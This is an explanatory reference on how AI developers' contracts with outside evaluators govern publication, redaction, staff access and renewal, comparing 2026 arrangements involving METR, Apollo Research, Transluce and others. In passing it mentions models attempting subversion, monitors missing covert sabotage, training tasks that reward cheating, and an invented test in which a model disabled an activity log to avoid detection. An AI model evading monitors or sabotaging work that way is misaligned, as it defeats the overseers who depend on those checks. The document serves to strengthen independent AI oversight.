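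In September 2026 the companies promised much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Amodei also promised evaluators "ongoing access", with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged employee-level access too.

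The White House Accord on Super Intelligence added a weaker commitment. Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge and still hold a veto over every report.

In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders asked for firmer terms. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about the terms they worked under.

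Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details and that reviewers can tell readers when the cuts are large.

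Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. Closer checking is reasonable at first, because new evaluators make more mistakes, but a sign-off right means that an evaluator has to publish reports the company accepts before it is free to publish others. This is likely to produce the selection effect even if nobody at Anthropic intends it.

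Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms would be far more generous than any the two companies have announced, so they are probably not typical.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced its new arrangement with METR. OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators followed on 16 November. The public promises may have given the evaluators more bargaining power, since a company that had just endorsed editorial independence would have found it awkward to insist on a veto.

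### Approval, comment and redaction

In what follows, a strict clause is one that closely limits what the developer can do, and a loose clause leaves the developer room.

**Veto or comment.** Under a strict clause, the developer may correct errors and publish a reply, but the evaluator decides on the text. Under a loose clause, the developer must approve the text. A veto can influence what an evaluator writes even if the developer never uses it. Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October 2026 review, but readers can't know what METR would have written without it. Approval for "accuracy" carries the same risk. If an evaluator writes that a monitor failed to catch an attack, the developer may call this inaccurate because the monitor was never designed to catch it. Readers would learn more from seeing both statements.

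A loose review clause gives the company "reasonable time" to review the draft. If the company is about to release the model, three weeks of questions can delay a warning until customers already have the model. A strict clause sets a deadline, after which the evaluator may publish. It also names the reviewers, who should be able to spot factual errors or security risks. Press officers have no special ability to do this, and staff who will choose the next evaluator should preferably not see the draft before they choose.

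Unfixed security flaws justify a longer delay, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists responsible disclosure periods among its protocols. The delay still needs an end date, or the developer could keep a flaw secret by not fixing it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment that METR published in November. That term allows very broad redaction, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. A contract could list in advance the categories that may be redacted, such as unfixed vulnerabilities, personal data and training methods, and apply them equally to favourable and unfavourable findings. For example, a company that would publish a monitor's 98% detection rate should not be able to withhold a 60% rate as confidential.

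Even a careful list won't prevent every dispute. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that 30% of a company's training tasks reward the model for cheating. The figure is evidence of a safety problem, but it may also help a competitor understand the training. The contract could require the two sides to look for a substitute, such as "between a fifth and a half", before deleting anything.

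**Disclosing redactions.** The loose version allows cuts without a notice, so readers may wrongly assume that nothing worrying is missing. Under its October 2026 principles, METR may disclose whether a developer has made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. OpenAI refers to "large" cuts, which is a less useful threshold because a single deleted number can matter more than ten deleted pages. The strictest version would mark every redaction.

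Some restrictions take effect before anyone drafts a report. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The Hugging Face break-in involved internal models, so this rule could hide the kind of problem that led to the pilot. Transluce will at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A ban that expired after six months, or when the model was released, would protect OpenAI's product plans with less harm to the public.

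### What Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI

Unlike an ordinary redaction clause, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI addresses both deletions that the developer makes because a finding is embarrassing and things that staff tell evaluators in conversation. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion.

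The terms Mowshowitz quotes let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

This protects findings from the crudest kind of censorship. If Apollo concludes that OpenAI's monitors would miss covert sabotage, OpenAI can't remove the conclusion just because it would look bad. But the rule concerns the motive for a request, and outsiders can rarely prove a motive. OpenAI could object, perhaps sincerely, that the same passage describes how the monitors work. The report could then contain an alarming conclusion with little evidence, which the company's defenders could easily dismiss.

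If the evaluator cannot refuse a developer's "request" for redactions, the request is as strong as a right to redact. The contract should therefore specify who decides when the two sides disagree.

More unusually, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

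Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team switched off a monitor for nine days during training (the example is invented). Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for the gap in the monitoring records and cite those instead. If OpenAI declined to attest and Apollo couldn't get the records, the report might state that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement relevant to monitoring. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

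There are good reasons for such a rule. The engineer may have misremembered, or may know about only one of several monitors. An attested statement is also stronger evidence than an informal remark, because the company has to stand behind it. Engineers may also speak more freely if they know a careless remark won't appear in a public report.

A request for attestation could expose a source because it shows OpenAI what somebody said. If only four people knew about the monitor, managers could probably guess who had talked. The October dismissals make this worse, whatever the real reasons for them, because one of those dismissed said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. To limit the risk, a contract could let evaluators combine several statements into one request, forbid the company from looking for the source, and set a deadline for its answer.

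Attestation also fits badly with the AI Evaluator Forum open letter's request that companies encourage evaluators to report where their conclusions differ from those of employees. If half of a safety team privately thinks a model is too dangerous to deploy, that disagreement is important evidence. There may be no document that establishes it, in which case OpenAI would have to attest that its own staff were divided.

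Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but that doesn't help a worried engineer whom the evaluators don't know to ask for.

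Apollo considers it essential to be able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". The right covers all the other clauses, so outsiders can criticise the approved list and the attestation rule only because they know about them.

Structuring the project around specific claims may also protect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. In the OpenAI pilot, one such claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator that has agreed to judge this claim can't easily bury the answer in a paragraph about "areas for further study". But the developer could weaken the test by offering only narrow claims that are sure to pass, so the evaluator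 should help to write them.

### Supervisors, approved staff and rivals

Companies want to know what outsiders are doing in their offices, and measures under discussion in October included having company employees observe evaluators as they worked. If the agreement doesn't limit who may observe and what they may observe, a manager from the team under review could sit in on interviews, and employees would then be unlikely to criticise that team. Charnock and colleagues warn that the mere presence of evaluators may lead staff to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

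A strict clause gives the job to security staff and limits it to protecting information. They could control what leaves the building and record which files the evaluators open, but would not attend interviews. The clause should also cover draft reports. METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, and OpenAI will supply Transluce with devices. Company devices make leaks less likely, but they could let the company read an evaluator's notes weeks before the formal review. Evaluators can't write at home instead, because the notes may contain secrets. They therefore need a written promise that the company won't read their notes except in a genuine security investigation.

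OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them on security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest grounds. These grounds are legitimate, and listing them is better than letting the company reject anyone it likes. A developer with an unlimited right of refusal could gradually select the least critical people within a single evaluation organisation. Requiring a written reason for each refusal would make that harder.

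Limits on working for rivals are meant to keep trade secrets from passing between companies. One proposal Reuters describes would prevent evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Its effect depends on whether it covers individual people or whole organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and would have to choose between them if the rule covered organisations.

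Exclusivity also gives evaluators more to lose by publishing criticism, because it rules out the work with other developers that they could otherwise fall back on. An exclusivity clause meant to protect secrets can therefore increase self-censorship even if it doesn't restrict publishing.

OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period should apply to individuals, cover only similar work and be short. If someone finishes a four-month project and can't work at a rival for the next six months, but can return to the same company at once, the clause encourages them to build a career around that one developer.

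### Renewal, withdrawal and disputes

Access dependence arises most directly from the contract's renewal clause. If the clause is loose, the developer reads the report and then decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers may also be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings.

Transluce may have to write the report on its first project with OpenAI while negotiating the second. Its six-week pilot begins in early December, and the two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they have not finalised the details. Nothing suggests that OpenAI planned this overlap, and neither side could sensibly settle every detail of a larger project before trying a small one. They could still have agreed a minimum level of access for the second project before the first report.

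A strict clause commits the developer to the next assessment before the developer sees the draft report on the current one. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment, with public reports at least quarterly. They compare this with nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. An evaluator with a long contract would worry less about being invited back, but might grow too friendly with the developer's staff. The paper suggests that colleagues who don't work inside the company should review the evaluator's findings from time to time.

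The evaluator also needs the right to announce that an arrangement has ended. METR's terms for its Frontier Risk Report were looser and allowed a silent exit. A strict clause lets both sides announce the end and give reasons, and lets the evaluator publish what it has already found. Without such a clause, a developer that dislikes the early results can avoid the report by stopping the project.

When a developer refuses a request for access during a project, the effect is like a small withdrawal of access. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This is one of the best clauses in any of the agreements because it leaves control with the developer, which has secrets to protect, but makes an unreasonable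 refusal visible.

The terms need to name someone to settle disputes over what is confidential. Transluce takes disagreements with OpenAI first to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, though it can also go straight to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers and can read the disputed passage, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. Under the loosest terms, managers have the last word, so people embarrassed by a finding can decide whether it is confidential. Under the strictest, an expert from outside both organisations would read the passage in confidence and rule quickly. None of the arrangements compared below is known to include such an expert.

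### Real arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | It had no right to disclose findings | Everything, under non-disclosure agreements |
| METR's review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | The review and the terms behind it | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
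| METR's principles, October 2026 | Whether the developer made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | The evidence itself: Anthropic could redact any non-public information in November |
| Anthropic and METR's embedded team, October 2026 | Its risk analysis, with no company veto | Access to the company's offices, tools and systems |
| Anthropic and new evaluators, October 2026 | Reports that Anthropic has signed off | Sign-off, while the evaluators learn how its models work |
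| OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 | Two reports, with an account of limits and unanswered questions | Attestation, approved staff contacts and redaction requests |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | Redaction; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | The choice of training run, within which METR sets its own priorities |
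| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | A report under its own editorial control, including refused requests | Further access, redaction requests and all results on internal-only models |

Some details of Anthropic's embedding terms come from a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It reported that six people from METR were receiving nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company had no veto over publication of their risk analysis. That is a large improvement on a review that Anthropic could have blocked, although some of the evidence may still have to stay confidential.

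Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, has a different role from the other three. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. That may be very useful for safety, since the researchers who receive the findings can act on them immediately. But outsiders shouldn't count it as a full independent assessment just because OpenAI announced it alongside the others.

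### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics compared OpenAI's agreements to Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

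Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but the factual part of the criticism is right. Transluce, one of the company's own partners, wrote that its access was "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but the Accord asked for much less.

OpenAI has done better on its promise of editorial independence. Transluce controls its own report, subject to the restrictions on confidential material and internal models, and Apollo's findings can't be withheld merely because they are unfavourable. Both evaluators can tell readers about their terms, whereas the contracts OpenAI published in 2025 treated the terms as confidential.

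The company also had reasons to start cautiously. Its Slack channels presumably mix personal information and business plans with discussions of safety, and these are hard to separate. Some of the systems that most need checking, such as the barriers that stop AI agents from reaching the internet, are also those an attacker would most like to understand. A company preparing to sell shares to the public also has to worry, as Charnock and colleagues describe, that legal proceedings may later force the disclosure of documents it shows to evaluators, including board minutes and incident reports.

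These fears are a good argument against unlimited access to Slack, but a weaker one for the list of approved employees, since Apollo's evaluators already work under confidentiality rules and OpenAI can ask for redactions before publication. The list reduces the know-how evaluators might carry away, but it does so by controlling which concerns they hear about.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no established standards and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. The follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 will be an early test of whether that access grows, and whether it still grows if the first report is critical.

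### A model set of clauses

An evaluator is unlikely to get every clause it asks for. One with little bargaining power should probably insist first on the right to publish its terms, because readers can then take its concessions into account. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| The evaluator decides the text of the report. The developer may comment and publish a reply. | The developer blocks or rewrites criticism. |
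| Named reviewers have ten working days, after which the evaluator may publish. It will withhold details of an unfixed security flaw for up to 90 days. | The developer delays a warning until it no longer matters. |
| The developer may remove only the kinds of information on an agreed list, whether favourable or not. Both sides will first look for a less revealing substitute. | The developer calls bad news confidential. |
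| The evaluator may always publish its verdict on each agreed safety claim. | The conclusion disappears along with the evidence. |
| The report marks every redaction and states whether the conclusions depend on it. The evaluator may publish these terms and any refusal of access. | Readers mistake a gap for reassurance. |
| Evaluators may speak privately with any willing employee. The developer will answer requests for attestation within five working days and will not look for the source. | Staff stay silent, or the developer stalls. |
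| Security staff may control what leaves the building. They will not attend interviews or read drafts, except in a security investigation that they disclose to the evaluator. | Supervision exposes sources and unfinished criticism. |
| Individuals may not do similar work at a rival for three months. Their organisation may work with anyone. | The evaluator comes to depend on one developer. |
| The developer commits to the next assessment before it sees the current draft. | The developer rewards mild reports with more access. |
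| Either side may end the work with 30 days' notice and announce why. The evaluator may still publish its results so far, under these terms. | The developer escapes a bad report by leaving quietly. |
| An outside expert whom both sides choose in advance will settle disputes within ten working days. | The developer judges its own case. |

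## Handling the developer's review and redactions

Even a good contract leaves the evaluator with many small decisions once the developer has read the draft. The developer's comments are likely to mix corrections, requests to protect genuine secrets, and complaints about tone, and they may arrive close to a release date. An evaluator that deals with them one at a time can accept twenty reasonable edits and end up with a much milder report. It should sort and record the requests so that it notices this change before publication.

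### Logging and sorting the requests

The evaluator should first save a copy of the draft exactly as it was sent to the developer. It should then log every request, including those made by phone, which otherwise leave no record. Each entry should include the original wording, the change the developer wants, the developer's reason, the evaluator's decision and the final wording.

In the invented test from the start of this reference, a model broke into a mock company network, switched off the activity log in three attempts and set off no alarm. The developer might send these four requests.

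| Request | Type | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the report, because the monitoring in the test was last month's version. | Factual correction | Checks the records. If the developer is right, adds the version and keeps the result. |
| Delete the commands that switched off the log. | Security | Agrees, and writes that the model used ordinary administrator commands. |
| Delete the statement that the monitoring covers 12% of the model's actions. | Trade secret | Offers "less than a quarter". |
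| Replace "switched off the activity log to avoid detection" with "made unexpected changes to system settings". | Presentation | Refuses, and offers to print the developer's objection. |

The developer should support a factual correction with a document, a security request with a description of a plausible attack, and a trade secret request with an explanation of what a competitor would learn. The evaluator can treat requests about presentation as advice. Developers sometimes describe a complaint about tone as a factual correction, and asking for the supporting document usually shows which it is.

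At the end of the review, the evaluator can count how many of the accepted changes made the report milder and how many made it harsher. A lopsided count, such as 24 milder, 2 harsher and 4 neither, is a good reason to have a colleague who hasn't dealt with the developer compare the saved draft with the final text. It doesn't prove that any single change was wrong, because developers look hardest at criticism. The evaluator can also publish the count without revealing any secrets.

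In its 2026 reports, METR disclosed the developer's edits in varying detail. For a September summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues said they had made minor wording changes, clarifications and a methodological improvement after Anthropic's comments.

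METR went further in May, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original to readers. In the original, METR noted, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might not have learned about problems that Anthropic had fixed.

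### Finding a substitute

Before deleting a fact, the evaluator should ask what the fact contributes to the argument, because something less revealing may support the argument just as well. The evaluator could give a range, a ratio instead of two amounts, or a summary of several documents. It could also agree to publish the fact later, once the fact has lost its commercial value.

A range must be wide enough to protect the secret, but every value in it should lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated attacks, and the true rate is 23%. Reporting the rate as "between 10% and 40%" would hide whether the promise applies, while "between 21% and 40%" would show that it does and reveal little more about the model.

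### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Substitutes are harder to find when most of the evidence is secret, as METR found in its November 5 assessment of how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

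The team had broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the assessment that lists data on several stages of training, computing, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

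The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in measuring each model's score. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how difficulty varies among benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

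METR's overall conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, also drew on evidence the public can't see. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and METR said a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. According to METR, the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in method rather than in computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

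### What a reader can still check

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can do | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. | Test the released models and try other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. | Weigh the published remarks by Anthropic's researchers | METR's reading of evidence that Anthropic removed |
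| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. | Watch how quickly later models improve | The details of the bottlenecks METR considered |

Even the first conclusion depends heavily on private data. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to defend, but outsiders can't reproduce those scores unless Anthropic releases the models.

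Mowshowitz also infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible, since METR found much of the missing evidence more informative than what remained. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. METR's overall estimate was close to the published 1.9, so the private evidence may have affected its confidence more than the estimate itself.

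Redactions can also make the remaining figures look more important than they are. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) gave 1.9 as the METR report's conclusion, though it was one estimate from one index.

The missing forecasts are a particular loss because readers could have tested METR's judgement by comparing them with Anthropic's next models. METR could leave such forecasts with a third party and publish them once the models are public, when readers could still make that comparison and competitors would probably have little use for them.

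The most useful statement about a redaction gives two verdicts, one based on the published evidence and one based on everything the evaluator saw. METR did something similar in its May review, writing that it would likely have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk based on the company's report alone, but that it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations. After a heavy redaction, two such verdicts would show readers how much the conclusion depends on evidence they can't see.

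### A figure just below two

On the same day, METR published its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read a private version of that report, which was more doubtful than the public one.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

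The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate, and the company expected any error to be on the high side. But a company whose research had sped up by a factor of 1.2 could have written the same sentence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gave the same impression, reporting that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. Readers could not tell from either account how close the estimate was to a factor of two.

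Readers had good reason to want to know, because METR thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The vaguer wording also seems to have protected little secret information, since a competitor would learn very little more from "about two" than from "not yet two".

METR could make this criticism only because it had both versions. It had also received a version with additional non-public passages for its earlier review of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

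Access to private evidence doesn't help the public much if the evaluator never compares that evidence with the public account. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. Evaluators should ask for both the private and public versions of a developer's report and agree in advance to judge whether the public one gives a fair impression.

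### Should the evidence be public?

Ajeya Cotra argues in a September essay that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. They should be able to read a report and form their own view.

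She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately because competitors face social and legal obstacles to sharing. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could participate properly in debates about safety standards. The evidence would also let others assess the evaluators.

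The last benefit is the most relevant to access dependence. Suppose two evaluators each spend ten weeks inside a company and conclude that the risk is low. One examined 500 records, while the other mostly accepted the company's summaries. If they publish only their verdicts, the reports look the same, and the company can keep inviting the lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Publishing their methods and evidence lets outsiders see which evaluator examined the records.

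Cotra works at METR, but she argues that the public should rely less on METR's authority, so her argument isn't self-serving in the obvious way. She concedes that limited staff time and redactions of intellectual property make complete openness impossible. The Hugging Face report, for instance, had an appendix on methods but omitted the investigators' prompts and code. She still thought a careful reader could interpret its evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment of Anthropic fell well short of that standard. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

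Developers reply that publishing some evidence would do harm. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument for anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly, because METR was studying what makes AI research faster.

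This reply is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A detailed account of why research sped up would mainly help a rival go faster, whereas an account of how a company trains its models to be honest could help a rival make its own models safer. Details of a monitoring system could help other companies build their own, but could also help attackers evade the original. Results usually reveal less than methods, so a company can often publish how often its monitor failed without explaining how the monitor works. But even a result can help competitors by showing them which approaches are worth trying.

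A developer also benefits commercially from secrecy whether or not the safety argument is sound, so its decision to remove something is weak evidence that publishing it would have been dangerous.

Developers can share information with others while keeping it secret from rivals. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report or, as Faisal reported, an explanation of each redaction. On December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White gave the same reason for all the redactions, which was that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it "a trade-off" that Anthropic continued to assess.

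Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11, arguing that good reasons not to publish the material did not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. This fairly answers White's reason, because the committee isn't developing AI models. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, or doubt that members of Parliament could interpret training data. A supervised reading room and technical advisers bound by confidentiality would address much of these concerns. The public would still have to rely on others to judge the material, but no longer on METR alone.

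Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report too, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepts them if METR could not have produced the report without them.

### Where redaction statements fail

METR opened both of its November 5 reports with a redaction statement. In the companion review, it said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. It gave a similar assurance in its May report on four companies, where it acknowledged that deciding what is important is subjective.

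An evaluator that misjudges a risk will probably also misjudge which deletions matter. Suppose it believes that copies of a model can't coordinate, and so treats a deleted passage about their shared memory as a minor detail. If it is wrong about coordination, the deletion was important, and a reader who could have spotted the mistake won't know that the passage existed. Marking every redaction would make reports untidy, but it would let that reader ask what was removed.

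Sometimes the evaluator can't explain a redaction without giving away the secret. METR said that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly for this reason. If an evaluator disclosed that the developer had removed "the amount by which a new training method cut costs", competitors would learn that the method exists and works. METR warns staff in its confidentiality policy against confirming that they lack access to something, since this can reveal information by exclusion.

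In such cases the evaluator could still give the type of redaction, its length and whether the missing evidence raises or lowers their concern, as in "trade secret, two paragraphs, makes us more concerned". Most readers would find that more useful than a vague description of the topic.

A redaction statement also can't account for evidence the evaluator never collected. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact, but it disclosed the change anyway, as Bot Mutiny reports. Evaluators should therefore start the log on the first day and record every change of scope. They should also write the draft as if the developer had no right to redact it. Otherwise they may leave out whatever they expect the developer to remove, and the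 log will be empty.

Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise the redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that its willingness to criticise them could affect its future access to companies. Brinsa points out that METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. METR may have thought many were unnecessary, or it may have had no settled view, and readers can't tell which. An expert who could read the removed passages in confidence, and who didn't depend on Anthropic for future access, would be freer to say whether the redactions were necessary.

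## Government institutes reporting on their own country's models

UK AISI and CAISI need the same permission as METR and Apollo Research to test an unreleased model, and they also answer to ministers who may want to attract or promote the companies being tested. Public money and official standing therefore don't necessarily make them freer than a charity to criticise a developer. Both institutes have published harsh findings, but their bluntest reports on individual models mostly concern Chinese models that anyone can download. There are several possible reasons for this.

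### Mandates without a right of entry

UK AISI has no statute of its own. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can change its task at any time. They founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute, focused it on crime and national security, and dropped bias and free speech from its remit. On the same day, the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic about using AI in public services.

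The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Companies' voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI policy.

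The American institute began inside NIST in late 2023, after an executive order that also required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and told it, among other things, to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing and a key part of NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". By October 2026, CAISI appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

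CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release, and the institute agreed to give them feedback on safety. The announcement did not specify what rights the companies had over published results. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements and made new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI tests models under similar voluntary arrangements and has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

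In its February 2024 publication policy, UK AISI said it would publish selected parts of its results, leave out proprietary, sensitive or security-related information, and keep its methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare for the tests. These reasons are sensible, but the policy doesn't require the institute to tell readers when it has left something out. It would also allow the institute to publish nothing about a troubling model.

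The AI Action Plan of July 2025, a presidential instruction, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. For American models, the plan asks for evaluations in partnership with the developers but does not require CAISI to publish them.

### Seventeen days without new models

In September 2026 UK AISI lost access because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request was unrelated to the institute's reports. A senior official said that the developers were "American companies" and that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

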